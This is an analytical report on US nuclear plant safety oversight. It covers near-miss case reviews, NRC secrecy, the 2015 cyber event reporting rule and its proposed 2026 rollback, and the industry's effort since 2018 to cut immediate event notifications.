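The event that drew an augmented team began on 28 March 2010 at the H.B. Robinson plant in South Carolina. An electrical cable shorted and caught fire, and the breaker that should have cut its power did not open. A bulb on the breaker was dark, which meant the breaker had no power to open automatically. Workers had replaced the bulb in November 2008, and when the new one stayed dark, they blamed the socket and asked for a repair. The repair crew never came, because they thought the bulb was unnecessary.

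After the reactor tripped, the operators did not notice for more than half an hour that the seals on the reactor coolant pumps had lost their cooling water. About four hours into the event, they restored power without checking whether anyone had repaired the cable, which started a second fire. Their training had not helped, because some valves in the plant's simulator moved the opposite way from the real ones when power failed.

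At Diablo Canyon in California, a repair disabled emergency equipment without anyone noticing. Two valves for emergency cooling water had opened too slowly in a test, so in February 2008 an engineer shortened the distance they had to travel. The valves then passed the test but no longer opened fully, and interlocks kept other emergency valves shut unless these two were fully open. The reactor ran this way for nearly 18 months. Workers could have opened the valves by hand in an accident, so the NRC rated the violations green.

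The Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland had a leaking roof. Workers counted 33 leaks in 2005, and in August 2009 they protected an electrical panel with a plastic sheet and a bucket. On 18 February 2010, water caused a short circuit that shut down one reactor, and a worn protective device let the fault spread and shut down the other. An emergency diesel generator started but stopped after 15 seconds because of a relay that was 3.5 years past its recommended life. In 2001, the company had stopped replacing these relays on schedule and planned to monitor their condition instead, but it never set up the monitoring.

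In January 2014, water got in during a winter storm and both reactors tripped again. The NRC's team found no violations and concluded that the company's response to earlier leaks could not reasonably have prevented this one. Lochbaum (2015) disagreed in *The NRC and Nuclear Power Plant Safety in 2014*. He wrote that rain and snow fall on every US plant, but no other plant's reactors had repeatedly tripped this way.

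The same review describes a dispute over backup equipment at the Catawba plant. On 4 March 2014, workers found that a bearing in one of a reactor's two emergency diesel generators had turned about 26 degrees out of position. The licence allowed 72 hours for repairs, and the NRC granted up to 60 more. Workers finished the repair on 9 March. The next day they examined the second generator, found a bearing that had turned about 6 degrees, and began another 72-hour repair period.

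If the operators had declared both generators inoperable at once, they would have had two hours to restore one or begin shutting down. Lochbaum accused the owner of playing games. The manufacturer later estimated that a generator would run normally until a bearing had turned at least 45 degrees, so the reactor may never have lost its emergency power. The NRC found no violations. But while the plant was relying on the second generator, nobody had checked inside it for the fault just found in the first.

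### Different totals for the same year

UCS has published two sets of totals. Its first reviews counted events, but its 2014 review also counted each reactor an event affected.

| Year of review | Events | Near misses counted by reactor |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 14 | 19 |
| 2011 | 15 | 19 |
| 2012 | 14 | 18 |
| 2013 | 10 | 14 |
| 2014 | 9 | 11 |

The number of events fell by 36 per cent and the number of reactors by 42 per cent. Comparing the 19 reactors in 2010 with the 9 events in 2014 would wrongly suggest a larger fall. The years are approximate, because Lochbaum assigned each event to the year in which the NRC reported on its inspection. A security event at the River Bend plant in Louisiana in March 2012 therefore appears under 2014.

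The choice of risk score can matter just as much. The NRC's first analysis of events in 1997 found no precursor with more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of core damage. Greenpeace, which used the NRC's latest calculations, listed four above that level that year. Later rescoring may explain part of the difference. Two of the four entries, dated six days apart, also concern a wrong setting at the St. Lucie plant in Florida, so Greenpeace may have counted one problem twice.

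A 2005 International Atomic Energy Agency report put near misses in its least serious category, for events that a company records internally without telling the national regulator. The events in the UCS reviews would be too serious to count as near misses under that definition. Student PIRGs' *Unacceptable Risk* (2011) used a different measure and counted about 70 failures in key safety systems in 2009.

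### Replies from the industry and the NRC

The industry's best objection concerns the Columbia plant in Washington state, which had three near misses in the UCS review for 2013. According to Dobken (2014), writing on NEI's blog, two were security inspections that produced no findings. The NRC ordered the third inspection because of a calculated rise in risk, but the calculation relied on a wrong assumption and the risk had not risen.

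Lochbaum (2014), in *The NRC and Nuclear Power Plant Safety in 2013*, defended the term "near miss" by arguing that the NRC sends teams only when it believes the risk has risen at least tenfold. That does not answer Dobken, because if a team finds no danger, there was no near miss, even if the NRC was right to send it when unsure how serious the problem was. Security cases, which made up three of the nine events in the 2014 review, are especially doubtful because the public cannot check whether they affected the core.

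Crystal River in Florida is another poor fit. In October 2009, workers there found that cutting a hole for new steam generators had cracked the containment wall. The mistake cost more than $500 million, but the reactor was shut down at the time and did not need its containment.

The term is easier to defend for a 2013 accident at Arkansas Nuclear One, where a temporary crane failed and dropped a heavy generator part, killing one worker and injuring eight. An NRC spokesman told the Los Angeles Times that one reactor had lost outside power for six days and depended on its diesel generators, which increased the risk (*Nuclear plant safety improves despite lapses, watchdog group says*, 2014).

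In the same article, an NEI spokesman called the UCS measure a "bogus arbitrary threshold" that did not correlate with safety performance, and said plants had experienced no more than a few safety incidents in the past decade. "Arbitrary" is unfair, because the threshold was the NRC's own, but his objection about safety performance had some merit. Lochbaum relied on a 1931 theory about workplace injuries to assume that fewer near misses would mean fewer accidents, yet a count of near misses is as poor a guide to risk as a count of precursors.

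NEI had also answered Greenpeace by pointing to the low scores. NEI Nuclear Notes' *Greenpeace and the Reality of Reactor Safety* (2006) noted that even the Davis-Besse corrosion had only a 0.6 per cent chance of damaging the core. This is a fair reply to the comparison with Chernobyl, but it does not make the event minor. The post admitted that the industry considered such a risk "huge". By the post's arithmetic, 100 reactors running for ten years with that damage would have about six core-damage accidents.

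The NRC's public replies were more general. In Time's *Nuclear Safety*, the agency said it had not yet read the first UCS review but that its oversight process had worked effectively. After a later review, a spokesman said the agency had started inspections whenever necessary, according to EE World's *Nuclear plant inspections need to improve*. Neither reply addressed Lochbaum's complaint that the NRC had sometimes known about faults and tolerated them until they caused an event.

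Published inspection findings are also a flawed measure of safety because differences between regions may partly reflect inspectors' habits. From 2000 to 2012, the NRC's western office recorded 154 minor findings per reactor, compared with 57 in the southeast, according to GAO figures that Lochbaum reproduced. The western office also recorded more than twice as many findings per hour of inspection, though the offices counted both hours and findings differently. When headquarters gave all four regional offices the same set of findings to rate, two rated them as less severe than the others did.

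### What the NRC withholds

The NRC keeps some information secret because it could help someone attack a plant. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, it removed at least 22 volumes of precursor studies, some of them decades old, from public view. It later allowed the release of analyses that did not describe uncorrected weaknesses an attacker could use.

For security inspections, the public usually sees only a cover letter. The NRC discloses that a serious security finding is "greater than green", but not its exact colour. In the River Bend case, the public could learn that a security officer had deliberately broken the rules and that the owner agreed to pay $70,000, but not what the officer had done.

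Lochbaum accepted the need for secrecy about real vulnerabilities but objected to how widely the NRC applied it. In October 2004, the agency began withholding licensees' documents about fire protection and emergency planning unless someone asked for them, although its own policy paper said most would not be sensitive. Some of the withheld documents described faulty equipment that increased the risk from fire. Others requested changes to a plant's licence, which the public had a legal right to contest but could not see.

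The NRC also kept a flood risk at Oconee secret. In June 2010 it required the owner, Duke Energy, to protect the plant against a failure of the Jocassee Dam upstream, after concluding that the flood would certainly cause all three reactors to melt down, but it withheld the correspondence. In April 2011, a month after a tsunami flooded the Fukushima plant, NRC staff held their annual public meeting near Oconee without mentioning the danger. A reporter obtained the records in 2013. Duke said the chance of the dam failing was minuscule. The NRC had openly discussed similar flooding problems at other plants, which makes its secrecy about Oconee hard to justify.

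### What outside analysis changed

The clearest result was that the NRC released hundreds of withheld fire protection and emergency planning documents when UCS requested them. It removed nothing from the fire protection documents and only personal details, such as home telephone numbers, from the emergency planning ones. This strongly suggests that the agency had not needed to withhold them.

There is less evidence that the reviews changed how the NRC inspects plants. UCS representatives gave their views at public meetings when the agency evaluated its routine inspections in 2013 and 2014. In 2013 UCS urged the NRC to check, after each special inspection, whether routine inspections could have found the problem earlier. Lochbaum repeated the recommendation in 2015, so the NRC had probably not adopted it by then. The number of special inspections fell over these years, but the reviews cannot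 show whether outside pressure contributed.

The Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS) continued the series with *A UCS Nuclear Safety Review* (2016), which counted ten near misses in 2015. Repairs that created new problems caused four of them. One company, Entergy, accounted for three of the ten and 64 per cent of the safety violations. UCS's *Near Misses at US Nuclear Power Plants in 2015* explained that the NRC analysed each event separately, which made it hard to tell whether Entergy's management was to blame. The UCS blog lists Lochbaum as a former contributor and Edwin Lyman as the group's director of nuclear power safety.

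## Cyber security event reports, 2015 to 2026

In November 2015, the NRC published a separate rule, 10 CFR 73.77, for reporting attacks on a plant's computers and networks. It designed its criteria for safety equipment around faults and mistakes, so they suit deliberate attacks poorly. An attacker can strike many plants at once from a distance, so the NRC may need to warn other plants even if an attack on one did no harm. Under the safety-function criterion, a licensee does not have to report malware that disables train A as long as train B works, although whoever planted it may be trying to reach train B. The safety criteria also omit some things an attacker might want to disable, such as intruder alarms.

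### How the NRC arrived at the rule

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the NRC rewrote its security rules. In 2007 it included cyberattacks among the threats that plants must protect against. In March 2009 it required licensees to protect the digital systems that support safety, security and emergency preparedness.

Licensees did not have to report cyber attacks until 2 May 2016, seven years after the NRC first required them to protect their computers. The delay was mainly for reasons unrelated to cyber security. The NRC's *Cyber Security Event Notifications* (2015), the notice that introduced the reporting rule, explains that the agency had moved the reporting provisions into a planned rule on weapons for plant security forces. The NRC proposed that rule in February 2011, but revisions to the government's firearms guidelines delayed it. In December 2013, NRC staff decided to separate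 the cyber provisions so that they could go ahead alone.

In the meantime, licensees voluntarily reported some cyber events in response to NRC security advisories. These reports alerted the NRC to problems such as malware in vendors' software updates. But the advisories set no deadlines, and the NRC could not be sure of hearing about every event.

NEI submitted most of the comments on the proposal. It objected that the plants' cyber security plans did not define the terms "compensatory" and "uncompensated", which the NRC had carried over from physical security. The NRC agreed and based the final rule on whether an attack had harmed the plant's safety, security or emergency functions.

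### The deadlines

The table shows the requirements in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Cyber security event notifications* as of July 2026. The examples come from the NRC's guide to the rule, *Cybersecurity Event Notifications* (2023). A "critical" device here is a digital device that the plant must protect because those functions depend on it.

| Time limit | What the licensee must report or record | Example |
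|---|---|---|
| One hour | A cyberattack that harmed a safety, security or emergency preparedness function | An attack disrupts the system that detects intruders |
| Four hours | A cyberattack that could have harmed one of these functions | An attack makes a critical device fail, but an analog backup keeps the function working |
| | A suspected or actual cyberattack by someone with access to the protected systems | A contractor starts an attack, whatever its effect |
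| | A report to another government agency about an event related to the cyber security programme, if no other part of the rule requires a call | The licensee contacts the FBI |
| Eight hours | Behaviour or statements that may indicate intelligence gathering or planning for a cyberattack | Someone sends an employee a targeted fraudulent e-mail, then telephones to get the employee to open it |
| 24 hours, in the plant's own records only | Vulnerabilities, weaknesses, failures and deficiencies in the cyber security programme | Staff turn off an alarm for maintenance and forget to turn it back on |

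Licensees make the calls to the NRC Operations Center over the same system they use for safety notifications. For the first three kinds of event in the table, the licensee must also submit a written report within 60 days. The 24-hour entries go into the plant's corrective action programme, which its staff use to track and fix problems of all kinds. The NRC first proposed a separate security log, but dropped it after a commenter pointed out that plants already used the corrective action programme for this purpose.

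The four-hour limit applies to an attack that "could have caused an adverse impact". NEI wanted the NRC to use "would" instead, as in the 2009 rule on protecting computers. The NRC refused because the 2009 rule concerned hypothetical future attacks, whereas a licensee reports an attack that has already happened. It also refused to limit tampering reports to acts with "malicious intent", because the deadlines were to depend on an event's consequences rather than its motive.

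Two commenters wanted the clock to start only after the licensee had decided that an event was reportable. The NRC replied that this decision could take hours or even days, and that a licensee could withdraw a report later without hurting its security performance indicators. The 2023 guide allows a preliminary check for ordinary mechanical or electrical faults when the signs of an attack are not obvious. Otherwise, it encourages licensees to report the event first and retract the report later if necessary.

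### Malware on a safety-related computer

Suppose technicians find malware on a computer that controls the auxiliary feedwater pumps. If the malware would have stopped the system from removing decay heat, the licensee must call the Nuclear Regulatory Commission within one hour, even if the plant did not need the pumps at the time.

If the malware could have done this but an analog backup kept the pumps available, the licensee has four hours to report it. Unlike the safety-function criterion, section 73.77 has no exception for a working backup, and in the guide's example the backup only extends the deadline. Requiring a report anyway is sensible, because an attacker who has reached one critical computer may know how to reach others.

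The reporting requirement can also depend on how the malware arrived. If an employee planted it, the licensee must call within four hours even if it could not have affected the pumps. If a worker connected an unauthorised memory stick and no malware or intruder got through, the licensee only has to record the mistake.

### A blocked attempt

Under the guide, the four-hour requirement for attacks that could have caused harm does not apply when security controls stop an attack and nobody exploits a critical device. The requirement also does not apply to attacks that reach only less protected networks, such as those outside the barriers around critical devices.

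The draft guidance had been stricter. Its examples of one-hour events included attacks that security controls had stopped. It also covered malware attempts on less protected networks, but a commenter warned that these were so common that reporting them would burden licensees and the NRC. The NRC agreed and narrowed the guidance to attacks that reached a critical device, system or protected network.

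The licensee must still call within eight hours about a blocked attempt if activity at the network's boundary gives credible evidence that someone is gathering intelligence or preparing an attack on a critical device. The plant's security staff decide what is credible. They might reasonably ignore a common virus that arrives by e-mail, but not a series of attempts aimed at the pump controls.

### A weakness that nobody has used

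In the last case, staff discover that someone turned off an access control on the pump computer for maintenance six months earlier and never turned it back on. They find no sign that an intruder got in. The licensee must record this within 24 hours but does not have to tell the NRC. Under the guide, if the weakness is a design flaw that could affect the whole industry, the licensee should consider voluntarily notifying the NRC so that it can warn other plants.

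This is much weaker than the treatment of similar safety problems. The licensee at Farley had to telephone the NRC about wiring that had never caused a fire, but a software flaw that exposed the same equipment to an attacker might be recorded only in the plant's own files. The cyber rule also depends on the licensee being able to tell whether anyone has used the weakness, which may be impossible if the control that was turned off would also have recorded the intrusion.

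The NRC's position on such weaknesses was not entirely consistent. When NEI asked for the word "would" in a draft provision on undetected access, the NRC replied that it wanted to learn of conditions in which an attack could have occurred, without waiting for the licensee to confirm one. It then deleted the provision as duplicative, but the remaining four-hour requirement applies only after the licensee discovers an attack. The 2015 notice said that an event allowing undetected access to a critical device would be reportable within four hours. Under the 2023 guide, if no attacker has taken advantage of such an event, the licensee only has to record it.

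### The older physical-security rule

The older rule for fences, guards and alarms also lets licensees log some weaknesses, but it uses a different test. According to the text on the legal reference site FindLaw, current in January 2025, the log covers failures that "could have allowed unauthorized or undetected access" if the licensee had not put other protection in place. Without that protection, the licensee must report the weakness within one hour.

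For example, if a fence alarm fails and a guard takes over the watch as the security plan requires, the licensee records the failure within 24 hours. If nobody is watching that section of fence, the licensee must call the NRC within one hour, even if no intruder has come near it.

The draft cyber rule followed this model, but the NRC abandoned the model when it dropped the term "uncompensated". The new test is clearer about attacks, but it no longer distinguishes weaknesses the licensee has compensated for from those it has left open. As a result, a plant must make an urgent call about an unprotected gap in its fence but may only need to record one in its network.

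### Keeping reports from attackers

Publishing a report about an open network connection could help someone break in, especially before the licensee has closed it, whereas publishing a report about a worn pump does not make the pump more likely to fail. Even a report of a failed attack can help the attacker by showing which plants noticed and which method did not work.

Licensees must protect Safeguards Information, the NRC's term for sensitive but unclassified details of plant security. They must follow special rules for marking, storing and transmitting any written report that contains it. Under the guide, licensees should preferably make telephone reports on a secure line, but should not delay an urgent report for more than an hour while they wait for one. This exception applies only to real events, not to drills or routine retractions.

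A licensee must normally use a secure telephone to report classified information. If it does not have a working one, it must tell the NRC as much as it can without revealing anything classified. During a serious event, the NRC's emergency managers can direct it to give the classified details over an ordinary line.

The NRC passes relevant reports to the Department of Homeland Security, law enforcement and intelligence agencies, which can compare them with attacks on other industries. It can also warn other licensees directly, and it runs a protected website where they can read threat bulletins. Plants can therefore learn from one another without the public being informed, but they depend on the NRC to do so. If the NRC misses the importance of a confidential cyber report, nobody outside the government is likely to notice.

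### No notifications in ten years

No licensee has ever made a notification under section 73.77, according to the NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026). Licensees have instead reported cyber incidents under the ordinary safety rules or under section 73.1200, which covers security events.

This may not matter much for attacks that caused harm. The 2015 rule did not require a second notification for an event also reportable under the safety rules, although it asked licensees to mention section 73.77. But the safety rules have no close equivalent to the eight-hour requirement for signs of planning or the four-hour requirement for attacks that could have caused harm.

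At least one such event probably occurred at a US plant in those ten years. The guide's examples include targeted e-mails and stolen access cards, and the NRC said it based many of them on real events at facilities it regulates or on discussions with licensees. Licensees may have decided that doubtful cases were not credible enough to report, or handled them under another rule. Voluntary reporting before 2015 had at least brought some malware to the NRC's attention.

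The absence of notifications also does not show how many weaknesses licensees have found, since these stay in the plants' own records. The NRC has to rely on inspections to see them. The NRC's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Security Inspection Program* says the agency voted on 3 April 2026 to change its security inspections so that they use about half the previous resources.

### The proposal of June 2026

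On 26 June 2026 the NRC published a proposed rewrite of its security rules, which would remove most of the separate cyber reporting duties. The proposal responds to a May 2025 executive order in which President Trump told the agency to revise its regulations and reduce unnecessary burdens. In the NRC's *NRC Proposes Major Modernization of Nuclear Security Requirements* (2026), chairman Ho Nieh said the existing rules reflected "the threats and technologies of the past". Cyber reporting is a small part of the plan. Nuclear News' *NRC proposes security regulation changes* (2026) reports that the proposal runs to 253 pages and also covers drug testing and spent fuel storage.

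The new section 73.77 would cover only a cyberattack that "adversely impacted a safety or security function". Licensees would report the attack under the existing safety or security rules, depending on which function it affected. The NRC would withdraw its cyber reporting guide. If a licensee reported an event and later discovered that a cyberattack had caused it, the licensee would have to tell the NRC.

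| Situation | Rule in force | Proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| An attack harms a safety function | One hour, then a written report | The deadlines in the safety rules, usually eight hours for the loss of a safety function |
| An attack harms a security function | One hour, then a written report | Usually eight hours, with no written report |
| An attack could have harmed a function but did not | Four hours, then a written report | No duty under section 73.77 |
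| Someone appears to be planning an attack | Eight hours | No duty under section 73.77 |
| Staff find a weakness that nobody has used | Plant records within 24 hours | No duty under section 73.77 |

Other rules would fill some of these gaps. The proposed section 73.1200 would require licensees to call within eight hours about tampering with plant equipment, even if the reactor kept running normally. Such tampering could include malware on a pump computer. Some signs of planning an attack might count as suspicious activity, which licensees would have to report to the police, the FBI and the NRC within four hours. Plants' cyber security plans already include tracking weaknesses, so staff would probably continue to record them.

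The NRC justifies the change by arguing that the separate notifications duplicate rules licensees already use. This argument is convincing for attacks that disable equipment, but much weaker for attacks that cause no harm, because the NRC created the four- and eight-hour requirements to get a warning before an attacker succeeded somewhere else. Ten years without a notification could be a reason to check whether licensees had understood these requirements, as well as a reason to remove them.

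The NRC also argues that it doesn't need written reports on eight-hour security events because its inspectors can follow up on the events at the next routine inspection. The NRC would then rely more on these inspections, which it has just decided to cut.

The Union of Concerned Scientists opposed the whole rewrite. Its *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) argued that the plan would let owners greatly weaken their protection against terrorist attacks. The NRC estimated that the whole package, including the changes to drug testing and guard training, would save $561 million to $1.01 billion over 30 years.

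On 17 July, the NRC announced an extension of the 27 July deadline for comments. The security rule was apparently still pending in late October, when the agency completed a different rule, on the use of government test data in reactor licensing. *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (gHale, 2026) called that rule the first major change to reactor regulations completed under the executive order. Until the NRC completes the security rule, the duties from 2015 continue to apply. In March 2026, the agency had extended these duties to reactors licensed under its new rules for advanced designs. Three months later, it proposed removing most of the duties.

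## The effort to cut immediate notifications, 2018 to 2026

The nuclear industry has been trying since 2018 to end most of the telephone calls that section 50.72 requires. On 2 August that year, Bill Pitesa petitioned the NRC on behalf of NEI to remove every notification requirement that did not concern a declared emergency. Licensees would no longer have had to call about a reactor trip, a seriously degraded barrier or a lost safety function, but they would still have had to file LERs.

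NEI mainly argued that the calls duplicated conversations already taking place at the plants. Licensees had procedures for telling the resident inspector about such events, and the inspector could tell NRC managers. NEI suggested that the NRC write standard instructions for inspectors on passing this information along. It also argued that deciding whether to call took engineers and managers away from the event, so ending the calls would improve safety.

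Three kinds of call had no matching LER: those about news releases, contaminated patients and major losses of emergency capability. NEI considered all three unrelated to reactor safety and described the first two as essentially "courtesy calls".

### What the commenters told the NRC

The NRC asked the public five questions and received 16 submissions, which it summarised in *Elimination of Immediate Notification Requirements for Nonemergency Events* (2021). Eleven came from NEI and licensees, who supported the petition. A private citizen and a nongovernmental organisation opposed it, and two citizens writing together supported part of it. The other two submissions were off topic.

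The licensees' best evidence concerned evaluations that the NRC never saw because they ended in a decision not to call. One commenter estimated that each licensee carried out 30 to 40 of these a year. From 2017 to 2022, licensees made about 2.3 calls a year for each reactor. At these rates, a licensee with two reactors would decide not to report between six and nine events for every one it reported. The estimate of 30 to 40 comes from one commenter, and estimates of the time involved varied widely, but the call itself may be a small part of the burden.

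Another commenter said the words "seriously", "significantly" and "could" in the regulation had caused strenuous debates within licensees' organisations and with the NRC. Another complaint was that training staff to make rare calls took time from other training.

Licensees also did not expect to miss reading other plants' notifications. They learned about events at other plants mainly from LERs, NRC inspection reports and notices, and INPO's database. Several thought the first telephone accounts contained too little information to act on. The Farley case is evidence against this, because staff there found their wiring fault after telephone reports from other plants prompted them to look.

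The nongovernmental organisation wanted to keep the calls about shutdowns, departures from the technical specifications, degraded barriers, unanalyzed conditions and safety-system starts. It argued that people may not recognise at first how serious a condition is.

Some commenters responded to the distraction argument by asking whether a licensee without enough people to decide if an event was reportable had enough to respond to the event. This is a good answer to complaints about the call, which the NRC estimated in 2000 would take about an hour and a half of work. It is less convincing for complaints about deciding whether an event is reportable, since that may need the same engineers who are trying to fix the fault.

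### The commissioners' conditions in 2021

In *Petition for Rulemaking and Rulemaking Plan on Immediate Notification Requirements* (2020), NRC staff rejected the claim that the notifications duplicated what licensees already told resident inspectors. Licensees told inspectors about events voluntarily, so they could change or stop the practice without the NRC's knowledge, and the agency could not enforce it. Inspectors were not always available, whereas headquarters operations officers were on call at all hours and had the equipment to pass information on quickly. If inspectors took over the reporting, the NRC would still need the reports and would be doing the licensees' work.

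The NRC partly accepted the argument about distraction. Calling about a planned news release requires little thought because the licensee knows immediately that it is planning one, whereas an unanalyzed condition can take much more work to identify. The NRC disagreed that calls about lost emergency capability were unimportant, because they allowed it to check quickly whether the licensee could still carry out its emergency plan. If the licensee could not, the NRC might have to act immediately.

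Calls about lost emergency capability had already fallen sharply without any change to the regulation. The NRC used to receive hundreds a year. In 2014 it endorsed an NEI document that clarified which losses were serious enough to report, and the number fell to about 50 or 60 a year. This removed much of the reporting burden, but plants still had to report major losses.

On 28 July 2021, the commissioners told the staff to go ahead with a new rule, but not to pursue changes that would make resident inspectors responsible for gathering, checking and passing on information that licensees already supplied. The staff also had to stop work if the rule's costs outweighed its benefits or if it would unacceptably reduce the NRC's awareness of events. The agency then closed the petition.

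### Six requirements to remove

In November 2022 the NRC published its regulatory basis, an analysis that comes before a proposed rule. The staff recommended removing six requirements, clarifying the guidance on two and leaving the rest unchanged (NRC, *Reporting Requirements for Nonemergency Events at Nuclear Power Plants*, 2022). The staff kept these recommendations after receiving twelve comment submissions. In June 2024 they sent the commissioners a draft rule to remove the same six requirements, with a covering paper, SECY-24-0049 (NRC, *Proposed Rule*, 2024).

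| Event that would no longer require a call | Time limit in the regulation | Would the licensee still file an LER? |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency cooling water enters the reactor coolant system, or should have, after a valid signal | Four hours | Yes |
| The licensee plans a news release or notifies another government agency | Four hours | No |
| Certain safety systems start after a valid signal or in response to plant conditions | Eight hours | Yes |
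| An event or condition could have prevented a safety function | Eight hours | Yes |
| A radioactively contaminated person goes to an outside medical facility | Eight hours | No |
| The plant loses a major part of its ability to assess an emergency, respond off site or communicate | Eight hours | No |

Licensees would still have had to call about reactor trips, required shutdowns, emergency departures from the technical specifications, seriously degraded barriers and unanalyzed conditions. The staff wanted clearer guidance for the last two.

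NEI had asked the NRC to remove all 11 requirements. The draft removed six, but those six accounted for about 70 per cent of the grounds licensees cited for their calls between 2000 and 2022.

The staff proposed to drop immediate notification for events that they considered unimportant to safety, that did not need prompt NRC action, or that the agency could track in other ways. It is hard to call the loss of a safety function unimportant to safety. Suppose mechanics find the wrong lubricant in both auxiliary feedwater pumps. The current rule requires the licensee to call the NRC within eight hours. Under the draft rule, the licensee would still have to call within four hours if operators began a shutdown that the technical specifications required. But if mechanics fixed one pump before the shutdown began, NRC headquarters might not learn of the problem until the licensee event report (LER)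 arrived up to two months later.

The two criteria overlap, so the licensee might still have to call because the fault was also an unanalyzed condition. The number of calls the draft would have eliminated therefore depends partly on how licensees interpreted the remaining criterion.

The draft also fits poorly with the argument about distraction. It would have removed the call about news releases, which takes almost no deliberation, and kept the criteria that use the words "seriously" and "significantly", which commenters said caused long debates.

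A less controversial part of the draft would have let licensees submit some notifications electronically. The NRC's example was an online portal that could send each report to the operations officer and to the team that tracks operating experience. Electronic submission would have made reporting easier without reducing what the agency learned.

### The estimated savings

The NRC estimated that the rule would have a lifetime net benefit of about $3.7 million with future savings discounted at 7 per cent a year, or $4.7 million at 3 per cent. The table shows who would gain and lose at the 7 per cent rate, after subtracting the cost of implementing the rule. The amounts are in 2023 dollars and come from the NRC analysis that accompanied the draft.

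| Group | Net gain or loss |
|---|---|
| NRC | Gain of $2.20 million |
| Industry | Gain of $1.72 million |
| State and local governments | Loss of $0.25 million |

The NRC would gain more than the companies that had asked for the change. The industry would gain about $18,000 for each of its 94 reactors over the life of the rule. State and local governments would lose money because some have their own requirements for the notifications the NRC would no longer receive.

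The total was uncertain, mainly because nobody knew how many calls licensees would make in future. The NRC estimated it at $1.6 million to $6.1 million, with 90 per cent confidence. Even $6.1 million is small for a national industry, so money is a weak reason to make or reject this change. It matters more whether the calls interfere with the response to events, and how useful an early warning is to the NRC and the public.

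### Objections from NRC staff

The 2024 paper acknowledged that NRC headquarters and the public would learn about some events later. The events would no longer appear in the Operations Center's database, in the agency's internal tracking system or on its website. The staff judged that LERs and normal inspections would keep the agency sufficiently informed.

One staff member disagreed and filed a nonconcurrence, the NRC's procedure for formal dissent. It included four objections, as the NRC summarised them:

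- Removing the reports went against the agency's principle of openness.
- The work would shift to resident inspectors, which the commissioners had forbidden.
- The staff had not shown that the NRC could make up for the lost information without relying on those inspectors.
- The draft did not fully consider new reactor designs.

The paper also included an alternative from a staff member, who proposed keeping the calls about emergency cooling, safety-system starts and safety functions, but considering a time limit longer than eight hours. The staff member also proposed keeping the call about lost emergency capability, or at least asking the states how removing it might affect their ability to protect people near a plant. North Carolina had raised a similar concern in 1999.

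A longer time limit looks like the better compromise, because the Clinton case suggests that the NRC does not always decide within hours whether to inspect. A limit of two or three days would give licensees more time to evaluate doubtful cases, and the public would still hear about the event weeks before the LER was due. The separate one-hour rule would still cover any event that led the licensee to declare an emergency.

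In their economic analysis, the staff had considered extending the time limits. They had also considered replacing the calls with LER requirements, which could have preserved a written record of the events that now have no LER. They preferred to remove the six requirements outright.

### When the clock starts for a doubtful barrier

The NRC addressed the debates over "seriously" and "significantly" through guidance. On 17 April 2024 it issued a draft supplement to NUREG-1022 to clarify when licensees must report degraded and unanalyzed conditions, and it completed the supplement that September. The supplement revised some of the guidance's examples of damaged barriers. Most importantly, if a licensee needs an evaluation to determine whether a condition meets the criterion, discovery now generally occurs when the licensee completes that evaluation.

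Suppose workers find pitted metal on a flange of the reactor coolant boundary at 9 a.m. on Monday 1 June, while the plant is shut down. At 9 a.m. on 3 June, the first measurements raise significant doubts about whether the flange meets the engineering code. The engineers finish their evaluation at 9 a.m. on 15 June and conclude that the flange does not meet the code.

| Moment from which the eight hours run | Deadline for the call |
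|---|---|
| Workers first see the damage | 1 June, 5 p.m. |
| Significant doubts arise | 3 June, 5 p.m. |
| Engineers finish the evaluation after two weeks | 15 June, 5 p.m. |
| Engineers finish the evaluation after six weeks | 13 July, 5 p.m. |

The first row is stricter than the older guidance, which already allowed time for analysis. But that guidance told licensees to report once significant doubts arose, even if the analysis was unfinished, so the supplement delays the deadline by 12 days in this example. If the evaluation takes six weeks, the delay is 40 days.

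In this narrow sense, the new definition gives licensees a reason to analyze slowly, because each extra day of evaluation gives them another day to call. Other pressures usually discourage deliberate delay. If the reactor is running, the operators must decide quickly whether important equipment is operable, and the licensee must report a required shutdown within four hours. If the reactor is shut down, the licensee loses money every day that an unresolved fault delays the restart.

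These pressures are weaker when nothing else depends on the answer. For example, workers might replace the damaged flange immediately, so the plant could restart while engineers were still deciding how bad the old part had been. Engineers might also do more urgent work before evaluating an old design error that seems unlikely to affect operation. The guidelines call for licensees to work faster on more significant problems, but an engineer may not know how significant a problem is until the evaluation is well advanced.

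GE Hitachi told the NRC about its control-rod problem at the start of an evaluation that took a year. If the company had been required to report only after finishing the evaluation, the NRC could have learned of the problem a year later.

The new definition also affects suspicions that turn out to be wrong. A licensee can now complete the evaluation, decide that the condition is not reportable and never call, so the NRC does not receive even a retracted notification. This saves time if the evaluation is right, but if it is wrong, the NRC has to find the mistake through an inspection, and inspectors have no notification to guide them. A fixed time limit on evaluations, after which the licensee had to report any remaining doubt, would reduce this risk while allowing time for analysis.

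### The proposal of September 2026

The staff had planned to send the commissioners a final rule on nonemergency notifications in February 2026, according to NRC presentation slides. Instead, the subject became part of a much larger package under the May 2025 executive order. The NRC announced the package in September 2026 as "Regulatory Enhancements for Reactor Licensing, Decommissioning, and Operational Oversight" (docket NRC-2025-1138). It also covers earthquake design, control-room staffing and the funds for dismantling old plants.

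As gHale reported, the proposal would "update" the requirements for nonemergency events. It would also revise the separate rule on reporting defects and reduce routine reporting and recordkeeping. The NRC's published summary does not list the notifications that licensees could stop making.

Pham's enforcement policy gives a better idea of the NRC's plans. It excused licensees from five kinds of call until new rules removed them, which suggests that the NRC intended to remove five requirements instead of the six in the 2024 draft, although its plans could have changed before September.

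The policy's end date also appears to have followed the schedule for the new rule. The NRC's *Rulemaking Activities Planned* (2026) shows that in February 2026 the agency expected to publish the proposal on 7 May and the final rule on 23 November. Pham's policy was also due to expire on 23 November. By 1 September, the planned dates had moved to 14 September for the proposal and 31 March 2027 for the final rule, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026).

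This delay leaves a gap of about four months. Unless the NRC has extended the policy, its staff can again cite licensees for missing those calls, even though the agency plans to change the rules in March. Licensees may therefore have to resume calls that some of them had recently stopped making.

The NRC allowed 30 days for comments on the whole package, half the time the staff had planned for the much narrower 2024 draft. If the proposal appeared on 14 September as scheduled, the comment period ended around 14 October. The staff planned an online public meeting to answer questions, but would not accept comments there.

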